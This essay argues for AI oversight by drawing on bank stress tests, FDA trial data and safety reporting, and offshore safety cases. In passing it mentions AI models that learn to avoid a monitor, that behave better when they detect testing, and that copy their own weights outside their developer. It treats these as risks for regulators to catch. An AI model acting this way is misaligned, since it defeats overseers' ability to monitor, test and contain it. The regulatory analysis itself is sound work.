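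Supervisors can also create these comparisons deliberately. Plosser and Santos cite a 2012 exercise in which Britain's financial regulator compared banks' estimates for the same hypothetical portfolio. In 2013 the Basel Committee published several similar exercises, including one on loans that covered 32 large banks. The Committee found that replacing a bank's own estimates with the median bank's could move its capital ratio by up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10 percent, although most banks were closer than that. It also found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in their assets, so a bank with a low average often did hold safer assets.

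An AI regulator could copy this with little effort by giving every developer the same transcripts to grade. Given the running example's transcripts, one developer might report 38 percent, another might leave out the refusals and report 54 percent, and a third might count them as correct and report 68 percent. The regulator would then know how to adjust the scores each company reports from its own tests, without any company having to reveal anything about its models.

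### Loan-by-loan data and the supervisor's own model

*Accounting for Financial Stability* (Bischof, Laux and Leuz, 2020) found that, going into the financial crisis, banks disclosed relatively little about the risks that mattered most. Banks gave more detail only after people had become seriously worried. The Federal Reserve responded to the crisis with stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession.

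Banks with at least $100 billion in assets supply the data on a set of forms called FR Y-14. Each quarter they report individual corporate loans of $1 million or more, with details such as the balance, interest rate, collateral and the bank's own rating of the borrower. They report individual mortgages and credit card accounts every month. The Federal Reserve uses these data in its own models to estimate losses instead of accepting the banks' estimates.

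A bank can still submit wrong data, but an official can check a loan balance or a missed payment against the bank's records. It is much harder to show that a bank's estimated chance of default was dishonest.

Detailed data also let the supervisor answer questions that nobody had thought of when the bank filed its report. For example, two banks might each have $10 billion in loans and report "moderate" overall risk, but the first has 5 percent of its loans in office buildings and the second has 50 percent. If more people start working from home, the supervisor might want to know how much each bank would lose with 20 percent of office loans and 4 percent of other loans in default, and half the money lost on each of those loans. The first bank would lose $240 million and the second $600 million. With only the overall ratings, the supervisor would have to ask both banks for a new report. In 2020,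 the Federal Reserve was able to run additional scenarios when the pandemic made that year's original one out of date.

This flexibility takes a lot of staff time. The Federal Reserve estimates that banks spend several hundred thousand hours a year in total on the FR Y-14 forms. Every 100,000 hours is a year's work for about 56 people, assuming 1,800 hours each. Banks with tens of thousands of employees can spare this time more easily than an AI company with a small safety team could.

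Banks also struggled to compile accurate figures for their own use. In 2013 the Basel Committee issued principles known as BCBS 239, which say that large banks should be able to combine their risk data accurately, completely and quickly, even in a crisis, and that reports to managers should be comprehensive, clear and useful. The largest banks had until 2016 to comply, but a decade after the principles came out, the Committee found that only two of 31 banks fully complied with all of them. AI developers can have the same problem on a smaller scale, as Anthropic did when it overlooked its contractor platforms.

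### Simple limits as a backstop

Regulators also reacted to gaming by making some rules less detailed. The leverage ratio requires a bank to have capital worth at least 3 percent of its total exposures, with almost no adjustment for how risky they are. The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Once countries have fully phased it in, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) can't fall below 72.5 percent of what they would be under the standard rules.

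Consider an invented bank with €100 billion in loans that must hold capital worth 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its own models put those assets at €25 billion, and the standard rules put them at €60 billion. Leaving aside differences in which kinds of capital count, the rules give these requirements:

| Rule | Capital required |
|---|---|
| The bank's own models | €2.0 billion |
| Leverage ratio | €3.0 billion |
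| Output floor | €3.5 billion |
| Standard rules | €4.8 billion |

If the bank adjusts its models to reduce the first figure to €1.6 billion, it gains nothing, because the other rules still apply. Those rules make gaming the models less profitable even if no official finds the fault.

The leverage ratio would work badly as the only rule. It requires the same capital for €100 billion of safe government bonds as for €100 billion of loans to struggling companies, so a bank could take more risk without holding more capital. Regulators therefore use it as a backstop alongside measures of risk. Behn and colleagues see their evidence as support for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, but they did not weigh the harm from gaming against the possible benefits of model-based rules, such as more lending.

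For AI, a comparable backstop would be a short list of safeguards required for every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, whatever its developer's tests show. A developer that wrongly rated a risk as "low" would still have some protection in place. But training compute is at best a rough guide to danger, so such a rule would impose safeguards on some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

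### The Federal Reserve opens up its own models

When supervisors run the models, banks have to rely on the supervisors' judgment. For years, the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models in general terms but kept the full details secret, partly to prevent banks from gaming the models. In December 2024, industry groups sued, arguing that the secrecy violated the federal law on how agencies make rules, as explained in Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Hintze (2026) reports that they also complained that the models' results were volatile and sometimes unfair.

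The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) offered the models and scenarios for public comment. The model documents cover the equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons behind them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests* reports that the package also included changes for banks that file the FR Y-14 forms. Publishing the models should make the reporting burden easier to debate, since banks can point to data that no model uses.

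In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' stress-test capital requirements until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that reflected the public's comments. Campbell reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) that it adopted final rules for the stress tests on 30 September by six votes to one. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028, each bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two test results. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

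Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses. All the large banks passed this year's test, then paid out record amounts to shareholders. We can't tell from the passes alone whether the banks are strong or the test has become too predictable.

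Inviting public comment may also produce less scrutiny than its supporters hope. The Federal Reserve received five comments on its proposed scenarios for 2026. Full documentation is most useful to people with the time and skill to study it, many of whom work for the banks.

The timing of disclosure can reduce gaming. The 2025 proposal would test banks' portfolios as they stood on 30 September, to allow time for public comment on the scenarios. If the scenarios come out after that date, a bank cannot rearrange its portfolio to suit them. An AI regulator could similarly have developers submit a fixed version of a model before it reveals the test questions.

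### Whether to reveal the test or the results

Economists treat publishing a bank's stress test result and publishing the regulator's model as separate decisions. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams find that revealing the model leads banks to game the test, but that keeping it secret can discourage them from making worthwhile investments for fear of failing.

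For example, three types of loan might each lose 10 percent in a recession, while the regulator's model predicts losses of 4, 10 and 16 percent. A bank fails the regulator's test if its predicted losses exceed 12 percent. If the regulator publishes the model, banks will make more loans of the first type because its predicted losses are lowest. If the model is secret, a bank that specialises in one type has a one-in-three chance of failing the test, and might decide not to lend at all.

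Making the test easier would solve the second problem, since a bank with a larger margin for error has less to fear from the model's mistakes. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be worthwhile, for instance if a shortage of capital would not do much harm. In a theory where banks report information about their own assets, Zhao (2023) finds a less intuitive result, that regulators should reveal their models when the rule for judging banks is more likely to encourage manipulation and otherwise keep them secret. Whether secrecy is the better policy therefore depends on how banks can respond.

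A similar trade-off applies to secret AI tests such as the White House's classified hacking benchmark, because a developer that doesn't know what counts as failure might remove harmless abilities as a precaution. A regulator could publish the subjects, grading rules and pass mark while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly.

Publishing results raises a different problem, which Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner analyse in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). Suppose each of ten banks must sell an asset for at least $100 million to survive. Five are worth $130 million and five are worth $80 million. Only the regulator knows which, so buyers pay the average of $105 million and every bank survives. If the regulator publishes all the results, buyers will pay only $80 million for the weaker assets, and five banks will fail.

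Suppose a crisis cuts the value of the better assets to $110 million. The average asset is then worth $95 million, and all ten banks fail if the regulator publishes nothing. Publishing every result would save the five strong banks. But the regulator could save seven by giving the five strong banks and two of the weak ones the same passing grade, because the average asset in that group is worth just over $101 million.

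This is a serious argument for coarse public grades in banking, although Bushman (2016) describes the overall effect of transparency on bank stability as unresolved. The argument gives little support to coarse grades for AI. Weak banks survive in the example because buyers accept an average price, but a dangerous AI model is no safer when the public can't distinguish it from a safe one. The argument also applies only to public disclosure, since the regulator needs the full results to decide which banks to group together.

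### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Banks and AI developers both know more about their own risks than regulators do, and both benefit from a favourable report. The banking evidence is therefore a good reason to expect AI developers to choose methods that suit them, especially once a score determines whether they can release a model. It is weaker evidence about which remedies will work, because bank supervisors have some advantages that AI regulators lack.

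The most important difference is that banks get frequent feedback. A bank can test its trading model against results every working day, but nobody can check a catastrophe estimate that way. Suppose a developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be 90 percent likely, compared with 99 percent if the developer were right, so getting through a decade without one would reveal very little about which estimate was correct.

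Banks can also express most of their risks in money. A supervisor can add losses on mortgages to losses on derivatives and compare the total with the bank's capital. Supervisors have no comparable way to add an AI model's score on a virology test to its success rate at hacking, so a single risk figure for a model involves more hidden judgment than one for a bank.

AI tests also differ from bank stress tests in that a model might behave better because it is being examined. A bank may rearrange its loans before a stress test, but examining the loans doesn't change how they perform. A supervisor can also run its own calculations from loan records alone, whereas old test transcripts can't show how a model would have answered a different question. An AI regulator that wanted to run its own version of a stress test would need access to the model.

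Mistakes are also easier to repair in banking. If a bank's losses turn out to be twice its estimate, its capital may still cover them, and it can often raise more capital. An AI developer has no reserve that could undo the release of a pathogen.

AI regulators could still backtest predictions about smaller, more frequent events. A developer might predict that its monitoring system will flag one in every 1,000 tasks its AI agents perform inside the company. Over 50,000 tasks, that would be about 50 flags. If the system raised 150, the developer's estimate was clearly too low, even though nothing catastrophic had happened. The regulator would have to define a flag in advance, and a model that had learned to avoid the monitor could make the forecast look more accurate than it was. But after a few such forecasts, the regulator would have some evidence about which developers tend to be too optimistic.

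## Medicines: patient-level data and the return to aggregate analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects far more detail than any AI regulator. When a company applies to sell a new drug, the FDA gets data on every patient in the main trials, and its staff can redo the company's analysis. While trials are still running, though, the FDA wants less detail. It has spent more than fifteen years trying to get companies to look for patterns first instead of sending a separate report for every serious illness.

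### What a drug application contains

Companies apply for FDA approval in a format called the Common Technical Document, which regulators in Europe and Japan also use. Module 2 contains summaries of the clinical evidence and the company's argument that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and Module 5 contains a full report on each human trial. The FDA also requires standardised datasets with each patient's treatment, measurements and side effects.

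In an invented trial, 200 patients take a new antidepressant and 200 take a placebo, a dummy pill. Each layer changes what the FDA knows:

| Layer | What the FDA learns |
|---|---|
| Summary | 60 percent of patients improved on the drug and 45 percent on the placebo. |
| Full study report | The company counted only patients who finished the trial. Of these, 90 of 150 improved on the drug and 86 of 190 on the placebo. |
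| Patient-level data | Most of the 50 people who stopped taking the drug were getting worse when they stopped. |

If the FDA counts everyone who left early as a failure, the drug's success rate falls to 45 percent (90 of 200) and the placebo's to 43 percent (86 of 200). Almost all of the drug's advantage disappears. A reader could do this calculation from the study report, but would need the patients' records to know whether it was fair, since some of the 50 might have left because they had already recovered.

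The company must also send the original case forms for patients who died during a trial or left it because of an adverse event (any medical harm during treatment, whatever its cause). The company therefore cannot send only the cases that favor its drug, and the FDA sees bad outcomes that a small random sample, like the transcripts in an EU Model Report, could miss.

### Europe is still deciding whether it needs the raw data

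For decades, European regulators have approved medicines with less data. The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee bases its clinical assessment mainly on summaries and study reports, as EMA (2022) explained when it launched a pilot of a more detailed approach. The committee can request patient-level data, but companies do not routinely send them.

From September 2022, companies could volunteer these data with their applications. By December 2023 the pilot had covered five applications, and 83 percent of participants who answered a survey saw added value in having the data from the start, according to EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*. Assessors could answer some of their own questions instead of sending them to the company. Data from individual hospitals also helped officials decide which trial sites to inspect.

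Five applications from volunteers are weak evidence, and the survey measured what participants thought of the data, not whether the regulators made better decisions. Respondents found statistical reanalysis most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweighed their risks. The report therefore suggested simple standard analyses for every application and deeper analysis of selected ones. It also found that European agencies needed more people who could do statistical programming.

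The agencies have since extended the pilot "until further notice" (Pink Sheet, *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews*). The European Commission has proposed requiring companies to submit the data with every initial application, and EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) discusses preparing for possible implementation. Europe's experience suggests that a regulator can work from good study reports, and that raw data help most when the decision is close and the staff know how to use them.

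### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Doctors who read only medical journals used to get a much rosier picture of antidepressants than the FDA did. Erick Turner and colleagues showed this in 2008 by comparing the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with more than 12,000 patients, with the published articles on the same trials. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the figures:

| The FDA's reading | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
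|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) looked positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51 percent) in the FDA's files. The published articles also overstated the drugs' benefit by 32 percent overall. The comparison does not establish who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted the bad results or journals may have rejected them.

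The distortion varied widely between drugs, which makes it worse for anyone choosing among them. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found that the benefit in the FDA's data was smaller than in the published results by 10 percent for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41 percent for nefazodone. If two drugs had the same published effect but needed these two corrections, the first would really be about one and a half times as effective as the second. Someone who compares AI developers using only the results they choose to publish could make the same mistake.

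Giving the regulator all the data did not automatically inform the public. In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another research team describes requesting the FDA's files on six antidepressants under the Freedom of Information Act. The files left out average results for nine adequate, well-controlled trials in which the drug had not beaten the placebo by a statistically significant margin. The researchers found data for four of these trials on a company's website.

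### Why the plan has to come first

The FDA could tell which trials were missing because it already knew they existed. A company needs the agency's permission to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States, and it submits a plan, called a protocol, that names the trial's main outcome. The FDA can later check the results against that plan.

Journal readers had no such check, so a company could switch outcomes. Suppose a trial's plan names patients' overall depression score after eight weeks as the main outcome. The drug doesn't change that score, but patients taking it sleep better after six weeks. An article that presents sleep as the main outcome can make the failed trial look successful even if every number it reports is accurate.

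*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found ten such reversals in a larger set of 105 antidepressant trials. The FDA considered 52 of these trials negative or questionable. Their fates were as follows:

- 27 remained unpublished.
- Ten became positive in print because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched the main outcome with a secondary one.
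- Five appeared as negative, but with an abstract that concluded the treatment worked.
- Ten appeared as negative without that kind of spin.

Journal readers therefore got a straightforward account of only 19 percent of the disappointing trials. To detect the switched outcomes, they needed the researchers' original statement of what they would measure, which might take up half a page. More detail in the articles would not have revealed the switches.

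The larger set added 31 trials of newer drugs to the 74 that Turner's team had studied. Subtracting the earlier counts suggests that 11 of the 16 disappointing newer trials were published, compared with 14 of the 36 older ones. In the meantime, journals and American law had begun to require public registration of many trials. Registration may have contributed to the improvement, and so may the embarrassment Turner's findings caused.

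A frontier developer could register its tests in a similar way. Before the laboratory test in the running example, it might file with the regulator a plan to ask 100 questions with the safeguards off, allow three attempts at each, and treat a score above 50 as a reason for concern. It would then have to explain the change if it presented the score of 38 with safeguards on as its main result. Naming the test in advance would also remove much of the advantage of selective reporting, as the calculation with five tests showed.

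Registration would be easier to evade in AI, however. A drug trial takes hospitals, patients and months of work, so a company would struggle to hide one. An AI developer can run a test overnight and, if the result is bad, register an improved version the next morning. The regulator would need access to computing logs to find the first run. It would also have to exempt exploratory testing, because safety teams often don't know in advance what they are looking for. A sensible rule might cover only the tests the developer intends to base its release decision on.

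### One report for every illness

During a trial, the company running it (the sponsor) must report certain harms to the FDA and to every doctor who runs part of the trial. These expedited reports are due within 15 days, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. They can save lives, because the FDA may have to stop a trial before anyone has finished analysing the results.

Most expedited safety reports on experimental drugs turned out to be of little use. The FDA's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 71 every working day. Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and other FDA officials checked a random sample of 160 from 2015 and judged only 22 (14 percent) informative, as they report in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016). They warned that the uninformative ones could make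 real dangers harder to detect.

Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, explains why the other reports fell short. A report should concern an event that is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug. Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three conditions, and more than half of the 160 described side effects that the sponsor had already listed. Sixteen of the 38 described events that doctors anticipate in such patients with or without the drug, such as a death from cancer in a cancer trial.

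With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly lie anywhere between 9 and 20 percent. The share may also have been higher in other fields, because cancer patients are unusually ill. The 14 percent figure doesn't measure how often officials missed a danger because of the uninformative reports. Even so, a reader who finds something useful in only one report out of seven will probably start to skim.

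Each report takes up doctors' time as well as the FDA's. If a trial runs at 200 hospitals and a doctor at each spends 15 minutes on a report, the doctors spend 50 hours on it in total.

### When one case is enough and when it is not

How informative a single case is depends on how often such cases occur without the drug. Suppose two people in a million develop a severe skin disease each year. Among 1,000 patients who take a new drug for a year, the chance of even one coincidental case is 0.2 percent. If one patient develops the disease, the sponsor has good reason to suspect the drug.

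Heart attacks in older people are different because an individual report can't show whether a drug caused one. Consider a one-year trial with 1,000 patients on a drug and 1,000 on a placebo, in a population where 2 percent have a heart attack each year. If the drug raises that to 3 percent, there will be about 30 heart attacks in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group. Each of the 50 reports will describe an older person with heart disease, and nothing in it will point to the drug. The evidence that the drug raises the risk comes from comparing the totals for the two groups.

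That comparison is still inconclusive. If the drug had no effect, chance alone would split 50 heart attacks at least this unevenly about one time in five. In *NEW Draft Guidance*, a presentation on the FDA's guidance, Gouge explains that statistical significance is not the threshold for reporting. Sponsors should also consider whether higher doses did more harm, whether the events happened soon after treatment, and whether other trials show the same imbalance.

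The FDA built this distinction into a rule in 2010. *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), the agency's draft guide to applying the rule, gives examples. A sponsor should report even a single case of an uncommon event known to be strongly linked to drugs, such as severe liver injury. If an event is rarely caused by drugs but is also rare in the patients concerned, such as a ruptured tendon, the sponsor may need one or several cases before reporting. If an event is common in these patients even without the drug, the sponsor should first compare the drug group with a control group, and report only if the event appears to be more frequent in the drug group. The sponsor must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction.

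Besides removing reports, the rule required rapid reporting of worrying findings from other sources, such as pooled analyses of several studies. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) describes uninterpretable reports as "noise" that hinders the agency's understanding of a drug's safety.

Drug companies had some influence on the result. The FDA's first proposal, in 2003, would have required reports of any event whose link to the drug could not be ruled out. Companies objected that this could produce two to ten times as many reports, and the FDA switched to requiring evidence that suggested a link. The companies were asking for less work, but they were also right about which reports would be useful.

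### Why the reports kept coming

The number of reports per experimental drug rose slightly after the 2010 rule. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. The officials who did the audit blamed legal liability, differences between countries' rules and unclear thresholds for reporting patterns.

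Liability gives a company a reason to report too much. It may be sued for withholding a report that turns out to matter, whereas an unnecessary report takes only a little of the FDA's time. Differences between American and international rules also encourage over-reporting. Under American rules, the sponsor decides whether the drug may have caused an event, while under the international guideline, the opinion of the doctor running the trial can also trigger a report. A company that wants one procedure for the whole world will tend to choose the broader test.

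Some of the resistance was better justified. In 2015 the FDA proposed that sponsors set up a safety committee and regularly compare the treatment groups while the trial was still running. Trials usually keep doctors and patients from knowing who is taking the drug, so that knowing cannot influence how they treat or describe symptoms. Sponsors told the FDA that repeated comparisons could reveal who was taking the drug and spoil the trial. They also worried about false alarms from comparing dozens of illnesses several times a year.

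The 2021 draft dropped the recommendation for a special committee and offered a way to delay the comparison. The sponsor first predicts how many patients will have a given illness. It then counts cases in both groups together, and separates the groups only if the total substantially exceeds the prediction.

This protects the trial but can miss a real danger. In the heart attack example, the sponsor would predict 40 cases among 2,000 patients and observe 50. The drug has increased heart attacks by 50 percent, but the combined total is only 25 percent above the prediction because only half the patients took it. A sponsor that had decided to investigate at 30 percent above the prediction would never compare the groups. If it had predicted a rate of 2.5 percent instead of 2, the total would match the prediction. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to use all available data for their predictions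 and to document their reasoning. If they can't predict a rate accurately, staff kept apart from the trial team can compare the groups periodically instead.

The FDA published its final guidance, which is not binding, in December 2025. The notice announcing it, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (FDA, 2025), lists new advice for small research programmes and rare diseases, and changes that further reduce the need to separate the groups. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) adds that the FDA will focus on whether a sponsor's process and reasoning are sound rather than second-guess each decision. That should reassure companies afraid to hold back a report, though it doesn't protect them from private lawsuits. No newer audit appears to have shown whether the share of informative reports has improved.

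### A database for cases and an analysis for readers

Part of the overload came from the format. Sponsors used to send expedited reports as PDF files, which officials had to open and track individually. The FDA called this practice "inefficient and labor intensive" (RAPS, 2024). The agency is moving the reports into the database it already uses for side effects of approved drugs, where software can sort and count them.

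In 2024 the FDA announced that the new format would become mandatory for trial safety reports on 1 April 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format*. Bernaus and Bournissen list it as mandatory from 1 October 2026. Structured records are much easier to search than PDFs, though putting an uninformative report in a database won't make it informative.

Regulators have made a similar change to the periodic reports that companies write about drugs already on sale. These reports used to contain long lists of individual cases. A 2012 international guideline, ICH E2C(R2), replaced them with the Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report, in which the company weighs everything it has learned about the drug's harms against its benefits. A list of cases doesn't show whether a side effect is acceptable, because that also depends on the drug's benefits. A rare side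 effect may be acceptable in a drug that cures a fatal disease but not in one for mild headaches.

Regulators still collect individual cases. In the European Union, companies must send serious cases to a central database within 15 days and non-serious cases from Europe within 90 days. Officials can search the database when they suspect a problem, and the periodic report gives them the company's interpretation. The FDA has proposed replacing the annual report on each experimental drug with a fuller international report covering the drug's cumulative safety record worldwide.

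### Who pays the readers

Companies pay a large share of the cost of reviewing their own applications. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753, slightly less than the year before, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fee excludes the company's spending on the trials and on preparing the documents. Companies also pay an annual program fee of $416,857 for products already on the market.

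The FDA expects these prescription drug fees to raise about $1.52 billion this year before inflation and other adjustments, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. By law, 20 percent of the total comes from application fees and 80 percent from program fees, according to the Federal Register. Most of the money doesn't depend on how many companies apply in a given year.

An agency partly funded by industry may still feel pressure to please it. But a drug company, unlike an AI developer that hires its own auditor, cannot look for a more lenient American regulator. It also owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

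Apart from New York's levy on large developers, AI regulators have no comparable source of money. The Institute for Progress wants $84 million a year for CAISI, which is about what 18 drug companies would pay to file one application each. If five frontier developers split that equally, each would pay about $17 million. That is 3.4 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that California treats as a large developer, so a fee based on revenue might be fairer. Without such a source of money, a regulator that demanded FDA-style data would probably not read most of it.

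### Which AI events to report one by one

AI regulators could use the FDA's distinction between events that matter individually and events that matter only as a rate. A rule on incidents and internal use might divide them like this:

| When to report | In a drug trial | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| After one case | A patient has severe liver injury. | A model copies its own weights outside the company. |
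| When the rate is unusually high | Older patients have heart attacks. | A monitoring system flags the actions of coding agents. |
| When a known problem gets worse | A listed serious reaction becomes more common. | A known type of jailbreak works more often on the new model. |

Suppose a developer's agents perform ten million tasks a month and its monitoring system flags one in every 1,000. If the developer forwarded every flag, the regulator would receive 10,000 alerts a month, which would take 833 hours to read at five minutes each. If a new model raised the rate to 1.3 per 1,000, an official reading the alerts might notice only that there were more of them. The developer could show the change immediately by reporting the two rates, 1.0 and 1.3 per 1,000.

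The higher rate might have an innocent cause, such as harder tasks or a more sensitive monitor. The developer could check by running the old and new models on the same tasks with the same monitor, which is close to a control group. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in its simulation with its staff's coding tasks.

Developers who filter their own alerts can leave out bad news. The FDA can accept that risk more easily because it gets the patient-level data when a company applies for approval, and can then check whether the company overlooked a pattern. California receives only summaries of internal use and has no routine way to make a similar check. If it accepted monthly rates instead of individual alerts, it would also need access to the underlying records, and developers would have to keep them.

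Patient-level data are useful to the FDA because its statisticians know how to reanalyse them. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a structured file with every question, answer, grade and test condition. An official could use it to count refusals differently and recalculate the running example's score in a few minutes. Going through the same 100 transcripts in a PDF would take days. A minister or journalist would get little from either version.

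### What drug regulators have that AI regulators lack

Patients who take a drug five years after its approval get the same molecule that was tested in the trial, so a detailed analysis of the trial remains useful. AI developers, by contrast, change their models, connect them to new tools and rewrite their instructions, sometimes within weeks. A regulator could spend ten months on a model's test results and finish after the developer had withdrawn the model.

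Drug regulators also have broadly agreed outcomes to measure, such as heart attacks or scores on the standard depression scales that psychiatrists have used for decades. A virology test for an AI model is only a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon, and experts disagree about what score should cause alarm. Reviewers can correct the score by reanalysing every answer, but they can't learn from this whether the test measured the right thing.

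Controlled trials are also harder to arrange for AI than for medicines. Anthropic could compare biological weapons plans written with and without its model, but no developer can let participants carry out an attack to see whether the plans work. Models can also recognize when they are being tested, a problem with no equivalent in drug trials.

AI regulators do have an advantage over the FDA in that they can easily repeat tests that involve only a model. The FDA can reanalyse a trial with 400 patients but could rarely run it again. A regulator with access to a model could repeat a developer's 100-question test the next day, with the safeguards off and more attempts at each question. It would need the exact version that the developer tested, so the developer would have to keep a copy.

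## Safety cases: an argument with its evidence attached

A regulator that has every patient's records or every test transcript still needs to know how the company used them to reach its conclusion. In a safety case, the company sets out that reasoning step by step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, strong enough to defend against criticism, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. "Acceptably" means that somebody has decided how much risk to accept. The setting matters because an argument about a model in a chat window may fail once the same model can run commands on a company's network.

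### Claims, arguments and evidence

The writer of a safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this oil platform is safe to operate". They divide it into sub-claims that together would make the top claim true, and keep dividing until each sub-claim is narrow enough to support with evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree.

An argument explains why a piece of evidence supports a claim. Suppose an operator claims that its crew can leave the platform within 15 minutes of an alarm, and its evidence is a drill that took 12 minutes. The argument is that the drill resembled a real emergency. An inspector can accept the 12-minute result and still reject the claim, because the drill took place in daylight and without smoke.

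The tree also lets a reader see how doubts add up. If a top claim depends on five independent sub-claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If the sub-claims aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. If one sub-claim is false, the company hasn't shown that the system is safe, though this doesn't mean the system is dangerous.

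### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

British nuclear operators wrote safety cases long before the offshore oil industry had to. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament introduced licences for commercial nuclear sites. A standard condition of today's licences requires operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits the operation must stay within.

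Oil companies adopted safety cases later, after a disaster in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, night-shift workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the large gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in 1990. He found that the platform's system of written permits for maintenance had broken down. A government inspector had visited the month before the disaster and missed this, and Cullen considered such inspections too superficial to test how a company managed safety. The operator, Occidental, had also received warnings that a long gas fire could destroy the platform, but its managers thought such a fire unlikely.

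Under the old rules, an operator could pass every check on its equipment without examining how the whole platform might fail. Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case identifying the major hazards and showing how it controlled them, including how the crew could shelter and escape. He thought the main benefit would be that companies examined their own operations, with convincing the regulator secondary. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

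An operator now needs HSE to accept its safety case before it can run a platform. Inspectors choose the hazards that worry them most, trace claims back to the evidence, and question whatever looks weak, but they don't redo every calculation. Later they go offshore to see whether the equipment and the crew's habits match the document. For example, if an operator relies on fire pumps that start automatically, an inspector can check that the switch is set to automatic. On the night of the Piper Alpha disaster, the pumps were on manual to protect divers in the water.

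The operator remains responsible for safety after HSE accepts the case. It must revise the case when it makes a major change, and review it thoroughly at least every five years. Neither California nor the EU gives its AI regulator this power to withhold acceptance, although the EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed justification for each model.

### An invented case for an AI model

A developer might claim that its new model "does not materially help a novice carry out a cyberattack". In 2024, researchers including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for arguing this kind of claim. Following the template, the developer lists the ways an attack could happen, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and explains how the results support the claim.

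The developer first has to define its terms. It takes a novice to be someone who has never worked in computing. The model's help is material if it raises the share of novices who complete a practice attack by more than five percentage points, compared with novices who have a search engine and existing public tools. The case might then look like this, with the last column naming the parts that a regulator could ask for separately:

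| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| We know the main ways a novice could attack. | Novices mostly copy earlier attackers. | Records of 200 past incidents | Threat models |
| Our exercises resemble real attacks. | Our practice networks are easier to attack than most real ones. | Ratings by eight security specialists | Expert judgement |
| The model adds little to what novices can do. | Novices did about as well without it. | 9 of 60 novices succeeded with the model and 7 of 60 without it. | Test results |
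| We saw the model's full ability. | Further work had almost stopped improving its score. | With safeguards off, the model alone solved 18, 26 and 27 percent of exercises after one, two and three weeks of work. | Elicitation effort |
| The claim will remain true while we sell the model. | We would notice any relevant change. | A list of changes that would reopen the case, such as new tools or further training | Conditions of validity |

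The third row is the weakest. The 3.3-point difference between the two success rates, 15 and 11.7 percent, is within the developer's limit of five. But with so few participants, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +15 points, so the trial can't rule out an effect three times the limit. Even if both groups performed equally well, the developer would need about 325 people in each to rule out an increase of more than five points.

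The claim and the result have to appear together, because a regulator that received only the top claim wouldn't know about this problem. A regulator that received only the two scores might notice how small the trial was, but wouldn't know that the developer had promised to detect a difference of five points.

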